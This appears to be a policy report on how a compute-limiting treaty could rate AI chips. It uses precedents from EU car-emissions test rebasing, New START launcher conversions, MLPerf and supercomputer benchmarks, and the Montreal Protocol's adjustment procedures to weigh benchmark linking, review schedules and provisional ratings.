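The European Union combined re-basing with double accounting when it changed its test for carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. Each carmaker has a target for the average emissions of the cars it sells in a year. Until 2020, officials used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test designed in the 1970s, to check compliance. By 2017 the gap between its results and real emissions had reached almost 40%, according to *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023).

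The replacement, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), uses a longer, more demanding driving cycle, so the same car usually gets a higher figure. If the EU had kept the old targets, many carmakers would have been in State B's position.

The European Commission introduced the new test for new models in September 2017 and for almost all new cars a year later, but judged compliance by NEDC figures until the end of 2020. To save carmakers the cost of testing everything twice, it let them calculate the NEDC figure by computer simulation. For cars sold in 2020, officials recorded both figures. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/1502* (2017) then used them to translate each company's target:

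new target = 2020 WLTP average × (2020 NEDC target ÷ 2020 NEDC average)

Suppose a company's cars averaged 100 g/km under the old test, against a target of 95, and 120 g/km under the new test. Its new target would be 120 × 95 ÷ 100 = 114 g/km, so it would still have to cut emissions by 5%. The same formula gives State B its cap of 1,375,000. The formula keeps each party the same percentage above or below its limit, unlike the reference chips that US officials used to translate computer thresholds in 2006.

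Suarez and colleagues calculated that, across all carmakers, the old target of 95 g/km became a reference value of 110.1 g/km. The 2025 target of 93.6 g/km is therefore 15% stricter than the old one, even though the two targets look almost the same.

The EU set its later targets as percentage cuts from the 2020 figures, so carmakers could make those targets easier by reporting high emissions in 2020. According to Müller (2018), the Commission accused them in July 2018 of inflating their results, which they denied. The use of two tests added to the temptation. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, warned that companies could aim for low figures on the old test, which still determined compliance, and high figures on the new one.

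Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* describes Commission documents that show how carmakers inflated their results on the new test. They ran it with depleted batteries or switched off the system that stops the engine at red lights. They also declared higher emissions than they had measured. In the group's example, these methods raise the figure for a 100 g/km car to about 110 g/km. A 15% cut from there sets the target at 93.5 g/km, only 6.5% below the car's true emissions.

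The European Commission responded by requiring carmakers to report measured as well as declared values for 2020, and the EU based the 2025 and 2030 targets on the measured ones. Carmakers could therefore gain nothing in those years from declaring too high a value. Under this change alone, they could still raise the measured value by testing a car with its stop–start system off. Declared values continued to determine the targets for 2021 to 2024.

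The translation was also slow. The European Commission published provisional figures in June 2021, and 63 of the 93 carmakers it had notified reported errors. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2087* (2022) confirmed the values for the 2021–2024 targets in September 2022, after carmakers had gone through all of 2021 without a confirmed figure. A chip treaty would have far fewer products to measure, and its parties could finish the calculation before the new caps took effect.

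The EU's experience is more useful for translating limits than for handling installed equipment, because its targets cover only new cars and officials never had to recount the cars already on the road.

### New START's disputed conversions

State B might want to disable its surplus chips instead of scrapping them. The United States did something similar with launchers and bombers under New START, and Russia disputed whether they still counted toward the treaty's limits.

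New START allowed each country 800 launchers and heavy bombers, of which 700 could be deployed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Launchers and bombers counted toward the limits until their owner converted or eliminated them, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The US Navy disabled four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. The Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*.

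In February 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that 56 of the submarine launchers and the 41 bombers were incapable of nuclear use. Together they made up about 12% of the total the treaty allowed. The United States replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could check that the tubes stayed sealed. Each side had a reasonable case. The treaty required the converting country to let the other confirm the result, and to give a demonstration if the procedure was ambiguous. But it had no rule for what to do if the other country was still unconvinced. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 without settling the dispute.

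Later evidence supports Russia's concern about the bombers. The Air Force estimated that it could restore nuclear capability to some of them for $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). After New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*), the Air Force announced that it was ready to make all 76 of its B-52s nuclear-capable, including the 30 that could carry only conventional weapons (TWZ, *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*).

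The evidence on the submarines is less clear. TRT World listed reopening the tubes as one option for the US government, and Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. But TWZ wrote that it was unclear how much work reopening the tubes would take.

State B could lower its total from 1,100,000 to exactly 1,000,000 by disabling one-eleventh of the arithmetic units in each chip, which would reduce each chip's rating from 0.55 to 0.50. If it did this through firmware, it could reverse the change within minutes. A reversible conversion would therefore give State A little protection if the treaty collapsed, which is when A would need it most.

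Drafters could require disabled chips to count toward the limit unless restoring them would take longer than making new ones, the principle US officials wanted for dismantled launchers in the 1970s. The B-52 conversions would probably fail that test. Another option is a second, higher ceiling that includes chips in sealed storage, much as New START's limit of 800 included launchers that were not deployed. B could then keep its 181,819 surplus chips, and A would know how much capacity B could quickly bring back.

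### When software makes installed chips faster

A software update can make all installed chips of a given type more productive within days without changing their TPP. The treaty would then become less strict even though no one had revised it.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents already depends on assumptions about software. *If Anyone Builds It* assumes that owners train with 8-bit numbers and achieve 50% of the chips' peak speed. The draft bans training runs at 10^24 operations. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to perform that many operations under this and two other sets of assumptions.

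| Number format | Share of peak speed achieved | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 50% | 4 years |
| 8-bit | 50% | 2 years |
| 8-bit | 75% | 16 months |

An owner who learned to train in 8-bit and then improved the program would cut the time needed on the same sixteen chips from four years to 16 months.

A treaty could count software gains by rating chips on measured work, but the parties would then have to re-rate the installed stock after each major improvement. State B's rise from 0.40 to 0.55 could come entirely from engineers getting 37.5% more work out of the same hardware. B would reach its cap after a 25% gain, so it would have reason to hide better software from inspectors or delay releasing it. This would probably affect Huawei more than Nvidia, because Nvidia's software is more mature and has less room to improve.

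Some improvements help every chip equally. If a new training method made all chips 25% more productive, A's total under measured ratings would rise to 1,250,000 and B's to 1,000,000. A would have to retire a fifth of its chips even though its position relative to B had not changed.

The parties could avoid this by measuring every chip against an H100 running the latest software, but the limit would then loosen as that software improved. For example, if new software made the H100 50% more productive and B's chips 25% more productive, the rating of B's chips would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. B could then own 3,000,000 of them instead of 2,500,000, even though each one did more work than before.

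It would be simpler to base ratings on hardware and respond to general software progress by lowering the cap or the training threshold. The parties would then need to re-rate installed chips only when software improved one type much more than the others.

If firmware switches on arithmetic units that the maker had declared permanently disabled, the chip's original rating was wrong. The parties should correct it at once for every affected chip and allow no grandfathering. Otherwise, a country could understate a chip's speed, install a million of the chips, and keep the excess capacity even after inspectors found out.

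## Can a benchmark stay representative long enough to rate chips?

A benchmark for AI chips probably stays representative for a year or two, which is shorter than the working life of the chips it would rate. MLPerf, the main set of benchmarks for AI hardware, replaced six of its seven training tasks between June 2025 and November 2026. A treaty could still rate chips by measured performance, but the parties would have to keep changing the tasks, and each change could alter how many of one country's chips count as equal to one of the other's.

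In the basic method, testers run a reference workload (a fixed computing task) on two kinds of chip and compare the times. If 64 H100s take 60 minutes and 64 new chips take 20, each new chip counts as three H100s. The result reflects memory bandwidth, links between chips and anything else that slows a real job, none of which TPP measures.

### How MLPerf works

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, whose training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality. Submitters run each task several times, discard the fastest and slowest results and average the rest, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Most results still vary by about 5% either way, so two identical chips could score 10% apart. That is too much variation to enforce a 5% margin for new chip types.

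In MLPerf's Closed division, submitters must train the same model as the reference version. MLCommons' older page *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* also lists using the same optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, as a requirement. Submitters may rewrite the software, and they may use shorter number formats if the model still reaches the target. The Open division allows other models, which makes its results much less useful for comparing chips.

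Submitters also choose how many chips to use, so ranking their results by speed doesn't show whose chip is faster. In the September 2026 inference round, AMD had the fastest result on one language model with 512 chips, while Nvidia tested systems of 288, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

Dividing by the number of chips doesn't fully solve this, because large clusters lose more time to communication. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that 8,192 Blackwell Ultra chips trained the DeepSeek-V3 model in 2.02 minutes. In November, 1,024 of them took 8.03 minutes. Eight times as many chips were only four times as fast, though the loss from cluster size alone could be different because the software also changed between the two rounds. A treaty test would have to fix the number of chips.

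### Which tasks MLPerf has dropped and added

| Training rounds | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 to v5.0 (2021 to June 2025) | NMT and Transformer (translation), SSD and Mask R-CNN (object detection), Mini Go (game playing), DLRM (recommendations), RNN-T (speech), 3D U-Net (medical images), ResNet-50 (image classification), GPT-3 (text) | RetinaNet (object detection), DLRM-dcnv2 (recommendations), Stable Diffusion v2 (image generation), R-GAT (networks of linked data), Llama 2 70B fine-tuning and Llama 3.1 405B (text); RNN-T, 3D U-Net and GPT-3 also joined in this period |
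| v5.1 (November 2025) | BERT (text), Stable Diffusion v2 | Llama 3.1 8B (text), FLUX.1 (image generation) |
| v6.0 (June 2026) | R-GAT, RetinaNet | DeepSeek-V3 671B and gpt-oss 20B (text) |
| v6.1 (November 2026) | Llama 3.1 405B, DLRM-dcnv2 | Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning), DLRMv4 (recommendations) |

The H100 first appeared in MLCommons' training benchmark in November 2022, and Rubin first appeared exactly four years later. By then, MLCommons had dropped all eight tasks from the H100's first round. Of the tasks used in June 2025, only the fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, remains.

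Inference tasks change just as quickly. In September 2025, MLCommons added the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and replaced two older models, the text summariser GPT-J with Llama 3.1 8B and the speech recogniser RNN-T with Whisper. According to NVIDIA, the April 2026 round added a larger gpt-oss model, a model that reads images (Qwen3-VL), a video generator (Wan 2.2) and a new recommender. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that the September 2026 round tested systems that look up documents before answering, as well as AI agents on small devices.

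MLCommons mostly changes tasks because developers have moved to other kinds of model, but some tasks become too small. In November 2025, 256 Blackwell chips trained R-GAT in 50 seconds and 64 trained DLRM-dcnv2 in 43 seconds, according to NVIDIA. MLCommons had dropped both tasks a year later. Fine-tuning Llama 2 took 24 seconds on 512 chips. In runs this short, fixed delays such as starting up and synchronising the chips take a larger share of the time. Testers could use fewer chips, but they would learn less about how well the chips work in large clusters.

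### What the latest results would mean for Rubin

Rubin's lead over Blackwell Ultra depends heavily on the task. NVIDIA (2026) compared the two with equal numbers of chips in the November round.

| Task | Speed of Rubin relative to Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 reinforcement learning | 1.4 |
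| DLRMv4 | 1.4 |

Rubin has 1.6 times Blackwell Ultra's 16-bit speed and 2.3 times its highest TPP. All seven results are below 2.3, and most are close to 1.6. This is some evidence that TPP overrates Rubin for training, although Rubin's software is new and its scores will probably rise.

The average also depends on which tasks are in the suite. The geometric mean of the seven numbers (the seventh root of their product) is 1.56. Without the two tasks that MLCommons added in that round, it would be 1.63, so the new tasks lowered Rubin's average by about 4%.

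### Which Chinese chips have taken part

Few Chinese accelerators have run MLPerf. Alibaba's Hanguang 800 took part in the first inference round in 2019, and Huawei's Ascend 910 in a training round in 2020. Biren's BR104 and Moffett's S30 followed in a 2022 inference round. HardverFokusz.hu and The Decoder (*Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*) focus their coverage of the 2026 inference rounds on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

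MLPerf therefore provides no ready way to convert between Rubin and Ascend 950DT performance. A treaty would have to require both countries to submit their chips, and Huawei's engineers would need time to adapt the tasks to Ascend.

Chinese hardware is easier to find on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers. The November 2026 list includes a new China Telecom system with accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). But owners choose whether to submit results, and the list's current leader, the Chinese machine LineShine, did not appear on it before June 2026.

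### One supercomputer, three rankings

The supercomputer lists show how much a ranking can depend on the test, even when everyone accepts the measurements. Three tests are in common use:

- High Performance Linpack (HPL) solves a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. It mostly measures how fast a machine can calculate.
- High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) solves equations in which most of the coefficients are zero. The machine spends most of its time moving data.
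- HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem as HPL, but does most of the work in shorter formats and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy.

The table combines figures from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) with peak speeds from the June list. HPCG scores are in petaflop/s (thousands of TFLOP/s), and the other figures are in exaflop/s (millions of TFLOP/s).

| Supercomputer | Theoretical peak | HPL | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
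|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.74 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 7.9 |
| El Capitan (US) | 2.82 | 1.81 | 17.4 | 16.7 |
| Frontier (US) | 2.06 | 1.35 | 14.1 | 11.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.98 | 1.01 | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 0.54 | 0.44 | 16.0 | below 7.9 |

TOP500 (2026) reported that the ten fastest machines under HPL were the same in November, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives LineShine the same HPCG score.

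LineShine is 1.22 times as fast as El Capitan on HPL and 1.26 times as fast on HPCG, but only 0.47 times as fast on HPL-MxP, which allows lower-precision arithmetic. LineShine has no accelerators, so it gains much less from lower precision than El Capitan does. Aurora is more than twice as fast as Fugaku on HPL but about a third as fast on HPCG.

Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* describes HPL-MxP as an approximation of the arithmetic in AI training. HPL-MxP would be the best of the three for a compute treaty, but solving equations is a poor substitute for training a model. HPCG would be a strange choice because machines use so little of their arithmetic capacity on it. El Capitan reaches 0.6% of its theoretical peak on HPCG and Fugaku 3.0%, according to the HPCG Benchmark site.

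HPL has lasted since the first TOP500 list in 1993 because it cannot become too small. The operator chooses the number of equations, n, and the work grows with its cube:

operations ≈ 2/3 × n³

The HPL benchmark times how long a machine takes to solve a system of linear equations, and the system can be made larger as machines get faster. At one exaflop/s, ten million equations take about 11 minutes, and twenty million take eight times as long. A treaty could similarly define a family of language models of any size instead of one model. The family would stay useful for longer, but the parties would still have to replace it if developers adopted a different architecture. HPL still runs well on the newest machines, but its results don't indicate AI performance because it uses 64-bit arithmetic.

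### SPEC and its reference machines

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), another industry consortium, has published suites for testing ordinary processors since 1989. In its CPU2017 suite, each program's basic speed score is a ratio:

score = time on the reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine

The reference machine is an old Sun Fire V490 server. If it takes 1,000 seconds to run a program and a new computer takes 100, the new computer scores 10 on that program. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores for all the programs.

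A treaty should use the geometric mean too, because an ordinary average of relative times can depend on the choice of reference chip. Suppose an American chip finishes one task in 10 minutes and another in 20, while a Chinese chip takes 20 and 10. If we divide each chip's times by the American chip's, the Chinese chip averages 1.25 and looks 25% slower. If we divide by the Chinese chip's times instead, the American chip looks 25% slower. The geometric mean rates the two chips as equal in both cases.

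| | American chip | Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, American chip as reference | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Ordinary average, Chinese chip as reference | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean, either reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an ordinary average, each country would want its own chip as the reference, because the other country's chips would then use up more of its cap. The geometric mean avoids this problem because the reference cancels out when two chips are compared.

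SPEC offers no formula for converting scores from its 2006 suite into 2017 scores. It changed the programs, and a processor that led on the old ones may trail on the new ones, so no single factor can convert the scores. SPEC also changed the reference machine, but that alone would be easy to correct for. If the new machine were twice as fast as the old one on every program, all scores would halve.

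SPEC's history also shows how chipmakers tune for a benchmark. In 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as invalid because an Intel compiler (software that translates programs into instructions for the chip) had an optimisation aimed at one of the benchmark programs. Customers running other software would have gained little from it.

Under a treaty cap, chipmakers would have an incentive to score low rather than high, and Huawei or Nvidia could do so by submitting slow software. The parties could discourage this by rating each chip at the best score anyone achieves on it, including the other country's engineers. Those engineers would need the chip's documentation, and even then they would know the chip less well than its maker does.

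### Joining an old suite to a new one

When the parties replace a suite, they can keep the old ratings and connect new chips to them through a chip that has run both suites. Statisticians call this chain-linking and use it to join price indexes when the basket of goods changes.

Suppose chip A is rated 1.0 on the old suite, and chip B is 1.2 times as fast as A on that suite but 1.5 times as fast on the new one. A new chip, C, runs only the new suite and is twice as fast as B.

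Linking through B: 2 × 1.2 = 2.4

Linking through A: 2 × 1.5 = 3.0

A country with a cap of 1,000,000 units can own 416,666 C chips at the lower rating but only 333,333 at the higher one. C's maker would therefore want to link through B, while its rival would want to link through A.

If A and B keep their old ratings, each link gets one comparison right and the other wrong. A rating of 2.4 correctly makes C equal to two Bs, but makes it equal to 2.4 As when the new suite shows three. A rating of 3.0 gets the comparison with A right, but makes C equal to 2.5 Bs instead of two. The parties could remove the contradiction by re-rating A or B, but this would change the totals of everyone who already owns the re-rated chip.

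They could also take the geometric mean of the two links:

√(2.4 × 3.0) = 2.68

This compromise doesn't improve the measurement, but it stops either country from gaining the full difference. The parties should name the link chips, including at least one from each country, before anyone has run the new suite on them. Otherwise, each country would wait for the results and argue for whichever chip helped it.

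Even a reasonable rule can lead to large errors over time. In this example, the choice of link changes C's rating by 25%. If the links favoured the same country by that much at five renewals in a row, the total error would be a factor of 1.25⁵, or about three.

Old chips can also be bad links between benchmark versions. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it would do poorly on a task written for 4-bit training, and newer chips would get very high ratings by comparison. Those ratings might be fair for that task but not for others. Linking through recent chips and replacing only a few tasks at a time would be safer. MLCommons kept five of its seven training tasks in November 2026, enough for the parties to see whether a chip's rating had changed because of its software or because of the new tasks.

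### How to choose the tasks

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed basket | no links needed | tasks stop resembling current AI work |
| Basket renewed on a schedule | tasks stay fairly current | every renewal needs a link |
| Secret tasks | makers cannot tune for them | new chips may lack the software to run them |
| Each party nominates half | both have a say | each picks tasks that lower its own chips' ratings |

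A fixed basket of tasks would suit a treaty that lasted two or three years. For a longer one, renewing the basket on a schedule seems better, because otherwise the parties would have to negotiate whether a task was outdated each time one of them wanted to drop it.

Secret test tasks are hard to use with new hardware because engineers may need weeks to make a large model run well on an unfamiliar chip. A surprise test would therefore partly measure how complete the chip's software is. Each task would also stay secret for only one test. It would be better to publish the type of model in advance and withhold its exact size and data until the test. That would catch software written for one particular size, as in Intel's case, without penalising a chip for lacking basic software support.

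If each party nominates half the tasks, it will look for ones on which its own chips are slow. Suppose one Rubin matches 4, 5 and 6 Ascends on the three American tasks, and 10, 12 and 12 on the three Chinese tasks. The geometric mean of the six is 7.5. If China replaces one of the tasks at 12 with an unusual one on which a Rubin matches 40 Ascends, the mean rises to 9.1.

The parties could prevent this by discarding the highest and lowest ratios, much as MLPerf's submitters do with repeated runs. The geometric mean of the other four is 7.7 with or without the unusual task. This doesn't help if a country nominates three unusual tasks, so the treaty should also require evidence that developers use models like the ones in the test. The two countries might start close to agreement on which models to include. MLPerf's latest training suite already has two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5,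 alongside models from the American companies Meta and OpenAI.

Another option is to rate chips by a formula and use the benchmark only to set the formula's weights, as US officials partly did with Linpack in 2006. Treaty parties could test a dozen chips every few years and adjust the weights for short formats or memory bandwidth. An error in one chip's score would then matter less, and new chips could get a rating before anyone had written good software for them. But a chip with an unusual design might not fit the formula.

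### Why first scores are too low

A new chip usually gets faster during its first year or two, as engineers learn to use it. Mattson, Reddi and colleagues (2020) report in *MLPerf* that the best results for 16-chip systems improved 1.3-fold between the benchmark's first two training rounds, even though the quality targets rose. Nvidia's software raised some inference scores by up to 1.6 times between April and September 2026, HardverFokusz.hu reports.

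Blackwell is a good example because its rating would have crossed the figure on its specification sheet. Between June and November 2025, its performance per chip on Llama 3.1 405B rose by 42%, NVIDIA reported, thanks to 4-bit training and other software changes. By then it was three times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips, the H100's generation. The June ratio must have been about:

3 ÷ 1.42 = 2.1

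Under a benchmark-based treaty, Blackwell would have counted as 2.1 H100s if rated in June and 3.0 if rated in November. Based on its specifications, it would count as 2.5. Nvidia had not rerun the older chips on the newest software for this comparison, so part of the increase might not be specific to Blackwell.

Rubin is at the same early stage. NVIDIA has already achieved faster times on three tasks with newer software, though MLCommons has not verified these times. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) expects performance to keep rising. Smaller software teams may take longer to catch up. AMD (2026) introduced its first production-ready method for 4-bit training in the June 2026 round, seven months after NVIDIA's record with 4-bit training.

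Under a cap, low first scores would therefore favour whichever country had the less mature software, probably China. The parties could correct for this by estimating how much of its peak speed a new chip will eventually use. Suppose a chip has a peak of 2,000 TFLOP/s and does 600 TFLOP/s of useful work in its first test, which is 30% of its peak. If similar chips reached 50% after two years, the parties could rate the new chip at 1,000 TFLOP/s. This estimate would be too high for a chip whose memory bandwidth permanently limits its speed, so its maker should be able to get a lower rating by showing that the bottleneck is in the hardware.

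## How often should ratings be revised, and what applies in the meantime?

A new chip needs a provisional rating on the day it goes on sale, because agreeing on a final one could easily take most of a year. The formula behind the ratings can probably be reviewed less often, every two years or so, because governments plan data centres years ahead and each change to the formula gives them a chance to renegotiate the original agreement.

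### How many chips ship without a final rating

Suppose that before a chip gets its final rating, the maker's declaration and samples take a month each, the inspectors' tests two months, the negotiations between governments three and adoption two. That makes nine months. If the process starts when sales do, and the chip sells evenly for 24 months, the share of units that ship unrated is:

9 ÷ 24 = 37.5%

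Huawei plans a new Ascend generation every year until 2029. Its newest chip would therefore be unrated for nine months of each year. If the rating process took more than a year, the newest chip would never have a final rating.

Nine months is optimistic compared with past efforts. The United States and the Soviet Union needed more than three years to define an ABM test after the Americans raised the issue in 1975. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI systems. The bodies missed two deadlines and published the first standard in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A chip sold for 24 months from the start of either process would have left the market before that process ended.

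Sales are rarely spread evenly over time. If they rise in a straight line from zero, only (9 ÷ 24)² = 14% of the units ship in the first nine months. A treaty cap could instead shift sales toward the early months, because buyers who expected a high final rating would order early. Makers could submit samples six months before launch, which would leave three months of unrated sales, or 12.5% of the total if sales were even. But early figures can change, as Rubin's memory bandwidth did.

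### Calendars, triggers, escalators and delegated powers

| Method | Working precedent | How a party could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | US reviews of computer thresholds every six months from 1999 | launch a chip just after a review |
| Trigger | START's rule that a 10% change in launch weight made a missile a new type | stay just below the trigger, or hide the change |
| Automatic escalator | US income tax brackets, which rise with inflation | influence the index |
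| Delegated power to amend an annex | adjustments under the Montreal Protocol | delay the decision |

One possible trigger for a review is a 25% rise in a chip's measured throughput since its last rating. Blackwell's 42% gain on one training task between June and November 2025 would have met that threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators could adjust training limits when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Both triggers depend on someone reporting the improvement, and a country near its cap would have an incentive not to.

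In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider a threshold that adjusts automatically to stay at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. They warn that developers could not plan around such a threshold and that leading laboratories might disclose runs strategically to move it. It would suit a restrictive treaty even less, because each new largest run would raise the limit for everyone.

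An escalator could instead follow algorithmic progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes thresholds in "effective compute", which would index operations to a base year as economists adjust prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate the index, and the parties would have to choose a performance measure to base it on.

Fixed review dates are simpler. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, although they also favour a permanent expert body that would assess it continuously. The two approaches are compatible if the body can call an extra review. With continuous assessment alone, developers might face new duties without warning.

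The parties need to revisit training thresholds often, but can usually rate each chip just once. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a fixed training threshold becomes 1.7 times weaker after six months and 9 times weaker after two years. Better algorithms do not change a rating based on hardware.

### A power without a date, and a date without a power

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission is to amend this threshold "when necessary" to keep up with technology. It can do so by delegated act, without the EU passing a new law. The Commission could change the number or add further thresholds, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*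 (2024). It can also designate individual models below the threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the lower one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their estimates of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, for three dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007, which shows how hard it is to plan for a fixed number.

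France asked for an update to the EU's threshold for AI models with systemic risk by August 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and the Commission was preparing to brief member states on its plans in September 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Enforcement began in August 2026.

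California has the opposite arrangement. Its SB 53 law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law includes a yearly review because more models could cross the compute threshold over time. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). But the department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature would have to make them.

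A compute treaty should set a date for each review and give someone the power to act on the review. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years".

### Binding changes without ratification

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a fast and a slow procedure for changes. Countries can use the fast one, called an adjustment, to change the timetable for cutting controlled chemicals and each chemical's ozone-depleting potential. These potentials convert amounts of different chemicals into a common unit, as do the global warming potentials that the Kigali Amendment added.

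Under the Montreal Protocol, countries must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. They try to reach consensus and vote only as a last resort, by a two-thirds majority. No parliament has to ratify the decision. It binds every party, even those that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after the United Nations circulates it, according to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

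Adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that countries used both procedures in Copenhagen in 1992. They did so again in Montreal in September 1997, according to the United Nations.

Even the fast procedure would be slow for chips. Countries adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the process takes 14 months. A chip that sells evenly over 24 months would have shipped 58% of its units by then.

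The division between the two procedures would also suit a compute treaty badly, because countries could correct an old chip's rating quickly but would have to ratify an amendment to add a new kind of chip, which is more urgent. Drafters could avoid this by defining accelerators broadly in the main text and treating every new entry in the list of ratings as an adjustment.

### How often countries use such powers

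Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, examined 691 environmental treaties, about half of which had an amendment procedure. Countries had amended the treaties with a procedure 1.42 times on average, and the rest 0.10 times. The frequency also varied with the type of procedure.

| Who can block a change? | Whom does it bind? | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
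|---|---|---|---|
| any party | everyone | 34% | 0.87 |
| any party, but only at adoption | parties that accept it | 20% | 0.62 |
| only a large enough minority | parties that accept it or do not object | 39% | 2.75 |
| only a large enough minority | everyone who stays in the treaty | 6% | 1.40 |

Treaties that allow majority decisions with an opt-out are thus changed most often. The procedure may not be the main cause, because countries that expect to update a treaty frequently have good reason to choose an easy procedure. The treaties' age probably doesn't explain the difference, since the median treaty of each type dates from 1993 or 1994.

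Letting countries opt out of new ratings would defeat the purpose of rating chips. Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, India had accepted only eight of 20 newly listed substances, China 11 and Australia none, according to Bélanger and Morin. If the United States could likewise reject a new rating for Rubin, the same rack would have different ratings in the United States and China.

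The Montreal Protocol allows some changes to bind countries that object, but few treaties do this, and those that do mostly limit it to minor matters. Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely to give every party a veto. Treaties that include China more often allow majority decisions, partly because China mainly joins large global agreements. A compute treaty would probably have to give the United States and China vetoes, but it could still follow the Montreal Protocol in letting agreed ratings take effect without ratification.

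### Three kinds of provisional rating

A provisional rating applies automatically until the parties agree on a final one. US agencies can similarly issue an interim rule that takes effect first and invite comments afterwards, as with the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

The parties could calculate the provisional rating with the existing formula, accept the maker's own figure, or assume the highest plausible value. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 units left under its cap and wants to use them all on a new chip whose final rating will be 5.

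| Basis of the provisional rating | Provisional rating | Chips the country can install | Their total at the final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing formula | 4 | 250,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Maker's declaration | 3 | 333,333 | 1,666,665 |
| Highest plausible value | 8 | 125,000 | 625,000 |

With a formula, a chipmaker can calculate the rating before it builds the chip, but it can also design the chip around the formula's gaps, as Nvidia did with the H20. The formula cannot rate a chip that lacks one of its inputs, such as a bit length.

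Accepting the maker's figure is the fastest method, but it rewards understatement. A penalty could offset this by adding the shortfall to the later rating. For example, a chip declared at 3 and later rated at 5 has a shortfall of 2, so it could count as 7 for the following year. An honest maker would then declare a little high to be safe.

The highest plausible value protects the cap best and gives the maker a strong reason to deliver samples and documents quickly, but it also gives the maker's rival a reason to drag out the talks. Erben and colleagues suggest similar caution in estimating training compute, where regulators could use the peak speed of the smallest number format even if that overstates the total. For a chip whose maker discloses nothing, inspectors could multiply its die area by the highest performance density of any declared chip. With an area of 800 square millimetres and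 a density of 50, the provisional TPP would be 40,000, or 2.5 H100-equivalents.

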